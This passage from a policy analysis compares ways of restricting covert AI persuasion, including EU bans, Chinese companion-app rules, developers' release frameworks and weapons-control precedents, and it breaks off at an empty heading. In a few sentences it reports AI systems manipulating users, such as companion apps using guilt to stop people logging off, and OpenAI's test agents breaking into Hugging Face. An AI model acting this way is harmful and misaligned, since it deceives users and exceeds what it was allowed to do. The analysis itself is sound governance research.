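The exclusion of military and national-security uses is harder to defend if the aim is to protect people from covert persuasion. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even if a private company operates them. An intelligence agency could hire a contractor to influence the public covertly with an AI system, and neither would break the Act if the system had no other purpose, though other laws would still apply. If the contractor also sold the system to political parties, the Act would apply, because the exclusion doesn't cover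 systems with mixed purposes.

The EU has a legal reason for exempting national security, which its treaties leave to member states. But the exemption makes the law the reverse of a weapons treaty, which restricts armed forces and leaves civilian uses alone.

### A ban that followed the harm

The EU's newest AI bans followed visible harm to people. In early 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, let users alter photographs so that adults and children appeared undressed. Digi24's *Interdicție la nivelul UE pentru imaginile sexuale generate fără consimțământ cu AI* describes the resulting scandal in several European countries. The Commission hadn't included a ban on generating such images in the AI Act amendments it proposed in November 2025. National governments and the European Parliament added it in 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

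The new rules became law in July and applied from 2 December 2026, less than a year after the scandal. The ban on manipulation took almost four years from proposal to application. Lawmakers were amending an existing act instead of writing a new one, which explains part of the difference, but they could also point to photographs, named victims and a product.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that create realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that create child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rules if the system is intended to create such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly create it without significant technical changes and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

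William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) stresses that capability alone doesn't trigger the ban. A general-purpose image generator can remain on the market if its maker filters the results, trains the model to refuse and corrects reported misuse. The firm thinks a provider would struggle to show adequate safeguards if it relied only on terms of use forbidding such images.

Because the lawmakers treated the image itself as the harm, a regulator doesn't have to prove significant harm, an impaired decision or a change in anyone's behaviour. An investigator can enter a request, look at the result and ask whether the person consented. But an investigator couldn't recognise a sentence as covert persuasion without knowing who wrote it, what they wanted and what the reader knew.

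Clear wording can also make a ban miss some of the abuse that prompted it. One of the images that caused outrage showed Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini. The new ban probably doesn't cover that image, because it excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. Lawmakers accepted this limit partly to protect freedom of expression.

On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they kept undressing apps off their services, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. It asked under the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms. Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to a German think tank cited in the Politico report. One day is too short to judge the ban, but the websites' continued availability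 shows that a rule can be slow to affect products that already have users.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that removing images after the harm is done, or relying on transparency, was not nearly enough (Sky TG24, *Deepfake sessuali e AI*, 2026). This is a good argument for restricting the tools as well as the images. But she made it after many people had already been harmed, and the EU managed to ban the tools only because that harm was so easy to see.

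### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to software that imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally with the public, such as companion apps. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025 that banned emotional manipulation. The draft also barred companies from setting "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions, and from making psychological control or addiction a design goal.

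Some of the draft's duties were much more concrete. Companies had to tell users that they were talking to a machine, remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave an emotional companion easily. A company whose app used guilt to keep people from logging off, as several apps did in experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, would have trouble meeting the last duty, and an inspector can check for this by saying goodbye to the app.

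Unlike the EU's ban, this approach doesn't require proof of significant harm in every case. But it covers only human-like products, which might not include a general assistant that slanted its political answers. The rules could also give companies more information to manipulate users with. The draft required companies to recognise users' emotions and signs of dependence so that they could intervene, but a company that knows when its users are lonely could use that knowledge to sell them something.

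The draft also prohibited content that endangered national security or spread rumours. A government that controls the press can use such terms against its critics. Lawmakers elsewhere could adopt the duty to let users leave without the controls on what a companion may say.

### UNESCO and the technology of the brain

Neurotechnology means devices and methods that measure or change the activity of the brain and nervous system. Doctors already use implants to treat Parkinson's disease, and companies sell headbands that they say track concentration or sleep. Feared uses include reading people's reactions to advertisements from their brain signals and influencing them while they sleep. The Commission's guidelines mention "dream-hacking" and "brain spyware" as possible future means of manipulation.

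In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. They called on governments to protect data from the nervous system, require informed consent and regulate products that could influence behaviour or encourage addiction. They also advised against non-medical uses on children. The recommendation also covers possible marketing to people in their sleep.

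The recommendation isn't legally binding, and UNESCO can't fine anyone who ignores it. But states can agree on it without deciding exactly which devices to forbid, which is useful when nobody knows which ones will work. If the fears prove justified, governments will have some agreed definitions and principles from which to write binding laws, and no company will have lost a valuable product to a premature ban if the fears turn out to be as exaggerated as those about subliminal advertising.

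UNESCO's member states may treat the recommendation as enough. UNESCO's constitution requires them to submit each recommendation to their competent authorities within a year, but not to adopt it. A company that wants to sell a manipulative headset can therefore choose a country that has done nothing. In the EU, it would already face Article 5 of the AI Act, although a regulator would still have to prove significant harm.

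## Limits on release set by scientists and AI developers

Scientists and companies can restrict a technology without waiting for a law. They often do so by assessing how dangerous the work is and going ahead only with precautions that match the risk. Biologists agreed on an early version of this method in 1975, and the largest AI developers now use another version to decide whether to release a model.

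### Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacterium might escape and spread, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers to defer experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses.

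In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with graded containment. Low-risk experiments could go ahead with ordinary laboratory precautions. Riskier ones needed special facilities and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. A few, such as those using DNA from the most dangerous germs, stayed off limits. The next year, the US National Institutes of Health made a similar scheme a condition of its research grants. It relaxed the rules in later years, as experience suggested that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

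As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause. Few laboratories could do the experiments. Those laboratories relied on the same funders and journals, and most of their leaders knew each other. Hardly anyone was losing money, since Genentech, the first big company built on the technique, wasn't founded until 1976. But most of the people who wrote the rules also wanted to do the research, and they left biological weapons and wider ethical questions largely off the agenda. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, decided the rules were not enough and temporarily halted the riskier experiments there.

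In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists thought such an organism was at least a decade away.

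In 2026 the limit on creating mirror bacteria was still a voluntary norm, not a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention would forbid a mirror bacterium made as a weapon, but probably not one made out of scientific curiosity. Scientists also disagree about how far research toward a mirror cell should go. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, could help produce long-lasting drugs, but it would also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell.

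Restraint on mirror bacteria is fairly easy because nobody can make one yet, few laboratories have the skills to try, and no company sells one. Advanced AI also has few leading developers, perhaps 5 to 15 by the EU code drafters' estimate, but they compete for customers. If they wait, they may lose the revenue that pays for their next model, whereas the risk for a biologist who waited in 1974 was that a rival might make a discovery first.

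### From threat model to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example of how a developer decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. The process has five main steps:

1. Staff write a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. OpenAI sets the bar for this at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
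2. They set thresholds. A model reaches the "High" biological threshold, for example, if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.
3. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. Automated tests come first, and experts may then investigate further.
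4. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision.

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. These might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring for misuse or limiting access to trusted users. A model at the higher Critical level also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI treats any test result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because users may later find ways to make it perform better.

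Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive can reject the advisory group's recommendation or decide without consulting it. Company leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms. A committee of the board can review a decision, and the board can reverse it, but the framework gives nobody outside the company that power.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar sequence built around "Critical Capability Levels". Staff set alert thresholds designed to trigger before a model reaches one of these levels. A model that reaches one needs a safety case (a reasoned argument that its release would be safe enough), and an internal body, which Google DeepMind doesn't identify, has to accept the remaining risk. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newsletter frontierrisk calls the governance section thin and criticises the company's reliance on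 its own judgement.

Google DeepMind's staff can also respond to an alert by moving the alert threshold if they think the model is still far from the critical level. This may be sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, but an outsider would have trouble telling whether staff moved the threshold for that reason or because it suited the company.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In the first version of its framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. The others were cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The company's rule at the time was not to release a model that it rated above "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). In 2024 it rated GPT-4o's written persuasion as just within medium, so the rule didn't stop the release.

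The blogger thezvi, who opposed dropping the persuasion category, wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that its Critical level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Even the 2026 models that beat champion debaters fell far short of that level.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in April 2025. OpenAI gave two main reasons. It thought that many of the problems needed solutions at the level of society, such as laws on labelling the origin of AI content. It also said that persuasion didn't meet its criteria for inclusion, though it didn't say which ones persuasion failed. There are five, and covert persuasion meets some better than others:

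| OpenAI's criterion | Attack on critical computer systems | Covert persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible path to severe harm | Yes | Yes, but often a long one |
| Measurable ability that closely tracks the harm | Mostly | Weakly, since tests measure opinions and small choices |
| Severe | Yes | Doubtful by OpenAI's definition |
| New compared with the tools of 2021 | Yes, if AI replaces skilled attackers | Partly, since propaganda is old but millions of tailored conversations are new |
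| Immediate or impossible to remedy | Often | Usually slow, though hard to undo if nobody notices |

The definition of severe harm excludes a lot. If an assistant secretly steered 100 million users into wasting $100 each, the total loss would be $10 billion, well short of the threshold of hundreds of billions. A stolen election would count only through any deaths or economic damage that followed.

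When OpenAI dropped the persuasion category from its framework, it ended the requirement to measure persuasion and consider the result before each major release. OpenAI is right that testing models can't solve every problem of political persuasion. It still prohibited using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and it investigated influence operations. But these limits on use work only where the company can see what users are doing.

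Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, praised the company for updating the framework but objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. OpenAI ordinarily assumes that a fine-tuned version of a model below the High level needs no extra safeguards, unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. This would be a poor assumption for persuasion, because Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 experiments that later tuning could make a large difference to how persuasive a model is.

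### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic do

Google DeepMind made nearly the opposite decision five months later, when it added harmful manipulation to its framework. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations for this risk that included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

In the April 2026 version, a model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen over the course of interactions with the model, and it must be reasonable to expect severe additional harm compared with a world without generative AI. This wording doesn't require the influence to be covert, so a model could reach the threshold by arguing openly. A model that secretly nudged people towards slightly worse purchases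 would probably not reach it.

The company calls the threshold "exploratory" and says it may change substantially. It recommends a middling level of security for such a model's weights, because manipulation does harm more slowly than some other threats and society may be able to defend itself. In the same version, the company introduced lower thresholds for significant but not severe risks in some other areas. It did not introduce one for manipulation, although most of the plausible harms from covert persuasion are significant rather than severe.

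Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro as part of this work. Google DeepMind (2026) presents the tests as a way to understand how manipulation works and to design better safeguards. The tests involved low stakes, so they didn't measure how close the model was to a threshold defined by severe harm. Google DeepMind is not known to have held back any Gemini model because of the manipulation threshold.

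Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, covers harmful manipulation as well as cyber attacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The company's separate voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes regular risk reports and a procedure for external review. Anthropic isn't known to have withheld a model because it was too persuasive either.

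### What the EU code asks for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is stricter as written. The text reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. It places particular emphasis on people who are "unaware of or cannot reasonably detect such influence", so it is closer to covert persuasion than Google DeepMind's threshold is.

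Developers who sign the code must set measurable risk tiers for manipulation, based on what the model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's present ability. Developers may use other criteria for less familiar risks if tiers are unsuitable, but not for manipulation. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards and reassess the model before going ahead, and may also have to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

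OpenAI's public response doesn't seem to meet this requirement. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with the code, has three tiers each for cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. The company calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, especially against influence operations. However, monitoring can't block a release that has already happened. The public document is only a summary, so OpenAI may have given the EU's AI Office more detail.

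OpenAI's argument for monitoring has some merit, because a laboratory test can't show who will use a model, how many people they will reach or whether those people will listen. But covert persuasion is also difficult to monitor. The company may see a campaign's instructions to its chatbot without knowing what the campaign told voters about the chatbot.

The code lets developers compare a new model with a "safe reference model", which can be one that was already on the market when the code came out in July 2025. The new model may need less scrutiny if it scores no higher than the reference model on tests of the relevant abilities and the developer foresees no materially different risk. This saves developers from repeating work, but it could make the persuasive ability of 2025 models an accepted baseline before anyone has established that it is harmless. The code guards against this by excluding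 any reference model that gives reasonable grounds for concern.

Signatories are also still working out what to test. CADE Project's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting where they discussed how to define realistic scenarios, such as manipulation through chatbots, apps or widely distributed AI content. Until a developer has settled on a scenario, it will struggle to say what score would make a release unacceptable.

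### Why cyber ability has blocked access

In 2026, developers withheld models because the models could be used to attack computer systems. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to selected organisations that could use it to find and fix software flaws. OpenAI then faced a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" Critical cyber ability in Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. A model reaches the Critical level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world systems without human help.

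In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident and the early evidence on Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards throughout training. The company paused some training for two weeks. On 1 September it classed Astra as Critical, and two days later it began a gradual release. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full functions.

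Cyber thresholds are easier to apply partly because the tests have clearer results. A model either breaks into a test computer or fails, and testers can usually check this without harming anyone, although the Hugging Face attack shows that such tests can go wrong. Persuasion tests measure average shifts on an opinion scale, and there is no specific number of points at which severe harm begins.

OpenAI's approach of acting when it can't rule out a danger also depends on decent tests. If developers applied the same rule to persuasion, they might have to restrict every leading model, since nobody can yet show that a model is unable to severely manipulate people over months of use. A threshold for persuasion therefore needs a minimum level of evidence as well as a safety margin.

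Delay is also more useful against hacking than against persuasion. If defenders get a model a few months before attackers, they can fix software flaws, and the fixes usually last. Companies can't fix voters' susceptibility to persuasion in the same way. Early access would help researchers study a persuasive model and warn people about it, but the warnings would have to reach almost everyone.

Finally, developers can separate advanced hacking from most of what their customers want. An office worker loses little if a chatbot refuses to attack a power station. Persuasion is much harder to separate from ordinary use, and developers have a commercial reason to keep it, since a chatbot that holds people's attention or sells them things can earn more.

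No developer is known to have blocked a release under a persuasion threshold. The closest case predates these frameworks. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, partly because it feared people would use it to write misleading news and impersonate others online. It released smaller versions first and the full model that November, after saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI was deciding about a single model, so it did not have to define what would count as too persuasive.

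### Fast decisions that are easy to reverse

Developers can act much faster than lawmakers, which is an advantage when a capability changes every few months. OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra the day after reaching its conclusion, whereas the EU's ban on manipulative AI took almost four years from proposal to application. Developers can also test a model before anyone outside knows it exists, and they can use versions without safeguards, which regulators and academics often can't get.

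The people who decide whether to release a model also profit from releasing it. A chief executive who delays a model loses sales immediately, while most of the harm from releasing it may fall on strangers. This conflict of interest is probably worse for persuasion than for hacking, because the harm is harder to see and so less likely to damage the company's reputation. Outside testing could help, but OpenAI promises it only when the company thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

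Competition can also weaken the safeguards. If a rival releases a dangerous model without similar protection, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm the release, judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly announce the change. It also promises to stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind likewise considers other companies' models when it judges the added risk of a release. This reasoning is sound for a single decision, since withholding a model does little good if people can get the same thing elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one strongly influences the standard for all of them.

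A company can also abandon its limits. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework without needing anyone's permission. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next risk level. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with a substantially different one. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. By 8 July, the policy had reached version 3.4.

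Some of these revisions are improvements, and a rule based on weak science ought to change. The National Institutes of Health also loosened the biologists' rules after 1975. But scientists couldn't relax the conditions on their own grants, whereas an AI company can rewrite its framework just when the old version becomes expensive to follow.

Governments can make voluntary limits harder to drop. GovAI notes that companies' frameworks have been a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, much as the Asilomar rules became conditions for research funding. Lawmakers could borrow thresholds for hacking and biological weapons that companies had already written and tried out, but companies have so far offered only an exploratory definition of manipulation and no agreed test for it.

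## Which features of past bans suit diffuse, dual-use technologies

Several scholars have compared past weapons rules to find out why armies obeyed some and ignored others. Their explanations were developed for states at war, so each needs testing before anyone applies it to a chatbot.

### Why some weapons rules hold

*Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) reviews thirteen kinds of weapon, from poison to nuclear bombs, and identifies six traits that seem to affect whether states accept limits.

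| Trait | Effect on regulation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | States rarely give up a weapon that reaches otherwise protected enemies or wins wars | Incendiary weapons, which can reach soldiers inside fortifications, remain lawful against them |
| Novelty | Mixed | States accepted early limits on bombing from the air but resisted limits on submarines |
| Deployment | Weapons in wide service resist bans, though states may limit their use | Campaigners against landmines needed decades |
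| Medical compatibility | States more readily ban weapons whose wounds field hospitals can't treat | Fragments that X-rays can't detect |
| Disruptiveness | Powerful groups try to ban weapons that threaten their position, and usually fail | The medieval Church's ban on crossbows, which threatened mounted nobles |
| Notoriety | Public disgust can overcome other obstacles | Landmines and cluster munitions |

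The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof looked only at bans and identified eight factors, which Scharre and Lamberth summarise. A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes needless suffering or can't be aimed only at soldiers, and less likely if the weapon has proved useful or does something no other weapon can. It also helps if the ban is narrow and clear, an earlier rule already covers the weapon, the public supports the ban, and enough countries join, including the ones that matter most.

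Scharre and Lamberth group such factors under desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how a state weighs a weapon's military value against its horribleness, and on how much the state wants to stop its enemies from using it. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether militaries can obey it in practice, whether states can check each other's compliance, and how many states have to agree. Early limits on submarines failed because they were impractical to obey. A submarine was supposed to let a merchant crew reach safety before sinking the ship, but surfacing to do this made it easy to attack.

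All of these scholars think a weapon's usefulness matters most, which seems discouraging for a rule on persuasion, since persuasion is useful to almost everyone. But a rule against covert persuasion would remove only the advantage of hiding. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who had read the chatbot's instructions still changed their views about half as much as people who had seen no notice. A campaign that obeyed a disclosure rule might therefore keep a good part of its influence, and so give up less than it would under a ban on persuasive software.

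### What thirteen weapons can prove

Six yes-or-no traits can combine in 64 ways, but Watts studied only thirteen kinds of weapon, so most combinations have no example. When several traits all favor a ban or all work against one, past cases can't show which of them mattered.

The traits are also flexible enough to fit almost any outcome. Watts cites blinding lasers both as a new weapon that states were slow to regulate and as one they could ban because nobody had deployed it. Landmines were effective and widely deployed, so they should have been hard to regulate, but he says patient campaigning overcame this. Each explanation is plausible, but someone making a prediction in 1990 wouldn't have known which trait would decide the outcome.

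Effectiveness is especially easy to judge in hindsight. Watts thinks states gave up chemical weapons partly because they had learned from the First World War that gas didn't win wars. The governments that discussed gas shells in 1899 didn't have that evidence, and legislators today don't yet know how well covert AI persuasion works outside experiments.

Watts accepts many of these limits. He says that politics, culture, timing and even personalities may matter more than anything about the weapon, and that a weapon can be hard to ban but still open to limits on its use. The lists are most useful for finding weaknesses in a proposed rule, and can't be used to estimate how likely it is to succeed.

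### Whether anyone can check

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines every modern technology that states have used as a weapon or weapons platform, to avoid cherry-picking cases. It identifies 24 technologies and counts some more than once because they changed so much over time, which gives 29 cases.

They argue that almost all technology is dual-use, so the label explains little. Two other properties determine whether states can check compliance with an agreement. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how deeply the technology is built into armed forces and the civilian economy. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to be highly integrated.

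Low distinguishability makes cheating hard to detect, so inspectors need to look more closely. High integration makes close inspection dangerous because inspectors may learn about other weapons or trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination a "dead zone", where inspections strict enough to catch cheating would also reveal too much.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
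| **Easy to distinguish** | Good prospects: long-range missiles from the 1970s | Possible with little or no inspection: warships, laser weapons |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Possible with close inspection: nuclear technology | Dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology |

Long-range rockets show how a technology can become easier to control. In 1964 the Soviet Union and the United States discussed freezing their missile forces, but both countries used similar rockets and launch sites for missiles and for space flights, so the Americans asked for inspections. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, armies were putting missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open launch pads. American intelligence could tell the two apart, so the government stopped demanding inspections and the two countries agreed on limits.

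Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But the technology has few uses, so an inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this helps explain why states accepted inspections under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Lasers have many military and civilian uses, but observers can usually tell laser weapons from civilian lasers, and states have limited laser weapons without inspections. Biology moved into the dead zone after about 1953, when the revolution in molecular biology began to spread it through the economy. States still agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe reasonably count it as support for their theory because compliance is so hard to verify. The treaty also shows that states can sign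 a ban in the dead zone, though they can't be confident that others obey it.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. Military and civilian systems will probably look alike from outside, and states won't want to show each other the software inside. Vaynman and Volpe call these obstacles "insurmountable", which is stronger than their evidence supports. Five of their 29 cases fell in the dead zone. AI isn't among the 24 technologies they studied, because they left out those that only improve other weapons, and they discuss it as a forecast at the end of the article.

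Covert persuasion has both problems. A partisan chatbot and a neutral one may run on the same model, and an inspector who read enough conversations to tell them apart would also read users' private messages. But Vaynman and Volpe's theory is about rival states. A regulator can order a company in its own country to hand over records and can punish officials who leak them. The company may still worry about its secrets, but it can't refuse as a foreign government can. The dead zone is therefore a much stronger argument against a treaty on covert persuasion than against a national law.

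For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest managing behaviour instead of limiting capabilities. States would watch for harmful actions and respond to them, but only after the damage was done. This trade-off is reasonable for attacks on satellites, because the owner will notice. The victims of covert persuasion may never notice, so a rule on behaviour also needs a way to detect the persuasion.

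Shaw and colleagues accept much of this theory but draw a different conclusion. They argue that the danger depends less on an AI model than on who uses it, what information it can reach and which decisions it can shape. They want developers, governments and weapons experts to agree on limits before a model is released and adopted, because there is much less room for restraint afterwards. In April 2026, their research centre brought more than 100 such experts to the Asilomar area of California, where biologists had met in 1975, and afterwards released seven principles. Several leading AI companies and governments have supported continuing the process. It could produce shared standards without solving the inspection problem, but the meeting was about nuclear and biological dangers, where nearly everyone agrees on what counts as a disaster, and there is no such agreement about persuasion.

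### A function instead of an object

The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue in *How (not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021) that the ban on blinding lasers is a poor model for restricting autonomous weapons, though campaigners often cite it as one. A blinding laser is one kind of weapon, whereas autonomy is a function that many weapons can have. A drone can look the same whether a pilot or a program selects its targets, and an army may be able to switch between them with a software update. Rosert and Sauer therefore prefer requiring human control to banning a category of weapon.

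This contrast is slightly overstated, because the laser protocol also depends on what a laser is designed for and how soldiers use it. But negotiators could still picture the banned weapon, and a manufacturer had to design, build and sell it.

Their argument applies even more strongly to covert persuasion. A general model can persuade, but whether it does so covertly depends on how it is used. A campaign could use the same model for a chatbot that gives its name and purpose and for a covert one that poses as a local resident. Inspecting the model alone could not distinguish these uses, so the rule would have to cover what the campaign does and what it tells voters.

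### General words and vague words

A rule about conduct still has to work when technology changes. Canfil (2026) argues in *Convergent Flexibility* that precise wording can prevent this, although diplomats often assume it strengthens a treaty by leaving less room for excuses. Canfil also argues that people confuse two kinds of imprecision. A general word covers a broad class, as "vehicle" covers carts, cars and lorries, while a vague word, such as "large", has an unclear boundary. A park that banned "horse-drawn carriages" in 1885 would have had no rule against cars a year later, but a ban on "vehicles" would have covered them.

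Canfil tested this on 450 lawyers and law students in a writing contest with about $25,000 in prizes. They advised on whether a fictional future treaty restricted a new satellite. He randomly varied whether the treaty's main definitions were specific or more general, whether the satellite had an ordinary or unfamiliar orbit, and whether the client was a neutral registration office or a government that wanted to launch the satellite.

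Participants usually said that the specific treaty restricted the ordinary satellite but not the unfamiliar one, and tended to say that the more general treaty restricted both. Working for the eager government barely changed their conclusions, but the reasons they gave focused more on the government's credibility and less on the text. This is good evidence that general wording limits what lawyers think they can plausibly argue, but weaker evidence that it limits governments, which can ignore their lawyers.

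Canfil adds two historical cases. The 1925 Geneva Protocol forbids the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and similar materials, but doesn't mention tear gas. The United States used powerful tear gases in Vietnam. When it later wanted to join the protocol, a 1969 government review concluded that most opinion favoured reading the protocol as a ban on tear gas. President Gerald Ford renounced most uses of tear gas in war in 1975. The protocol's general wording seems to have mattered, but the American government also wanted to join, and the change took ten years of argument.

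Canfil's other case, the novichok nerve agents, is less convincing. Russia developed these agents outside the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals, and after the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England in 2018, members took about two years to add such agents to the lists. The convention's general ban already covered novichok held as a weapon, so the loophole that Canfil attributes to the treaty's precision was only in the lists, which guide declarations and inspections. The case therefore supports combining a general ban with specific lists that members can update more easily.

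A ban on covert persuasion would miss a talking AI companion if it covered only "text messages that hide their sponsor", but would include it if it covered "communications" that do so. The EU AI Act's term "significant harm" is vague rather than general, because nobody knows how much harm is enough. Canfil's results suggest using general terms and avoiding vague ones. But he treats broad readings as a success, and in a rule about speech they can be dangerous. A government could stretch a general ban to cover a satirist who writes under a false name, so general terms need clear exceptions.

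### Eight features compared

The table compares features of earlier restrictions with what covert persuasion would allow.

| Feature | Precedent | Does it carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow object | Lasers designed to blind | Only as narrow conduct | There is no separate product to ban, but a law can name an act, such as inventing a human identity |
| Low utility | Chemical weapons, which seldom gave armies a decisive advantage | Mostly no | Persuasion sells goods and may win votes, though hiding it is worth less than persuading |
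| Visible violation | Limits on warships in 1922 and 1930 | No | A reader sees the words but not the sponsor or the instructions |
| Few producers | American and Soviet missile treaties | Only for the largest models | Small public models can become persuasive with extra training |
| Existing stigma | Poison | Partly | People already condemn impostors, but they accept a good deal of flattery and emotional pressure |
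| Purpose test | Chemical Weapons Convention | Partly | Persuading people is usually lawful, so the test has to ask whether someone meant to hide something |
| Peaceful-use clause | Environmental Modification Convention | Yes | It can protect open uses in health, education and campaigning |
| Review or expiry date | The 1899 ban on bombs from balloons | Review yes, automatic expiry less so | Methods change quickly, but a ban may lapse just as the practice becomes profitable |

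Legislators control only some of these features. They can write a purpose test, a peaceful-use clause or a review date into any law, and careful drafting of this kind can avoid restricting honest users. But several earlier rules were easy to keep because the technology was less useful, violations were more visible and there were fewer producers. Those conditions depend mostly on the technology, and legislators can't create them for covert persuasion, so drafting alone can't make dishonest users obey.

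Poison is perhaps the closest old weapon to covert persuasion. Many people can obtain it, farms and hospitals use similar substances for legitimate purposes, and it works best when the victim suspects nothing. Watts notes that rulers had reason to fear poison because it was so useful for assassinations, yet states have mostly kept it out of war. He says this is partly because people find it revolting and it depends on deceit, but he also suggests that the ban was easier to accept because poison mattered more to assassins than to armies. The stigma has restrained soldiers better than secret services, as the poisoning in England shows. That is a bad sign for a treaty on covert persuasion, because secret services are among the most likely to use it.

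The purpose test is also somewhat less effective for persuasive models. Inspectors can compare the amount of chlorine in a store with its stated purpose, but a model has no equivalent quantity to check, because the same copy can advise one person or a million. The circumstances in which a model is used may still reveal its purpose. For example, a campaign that ran 500 accounts, each with an invented name and family, would be hard to explain as innocent.

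### How far the capability has spread

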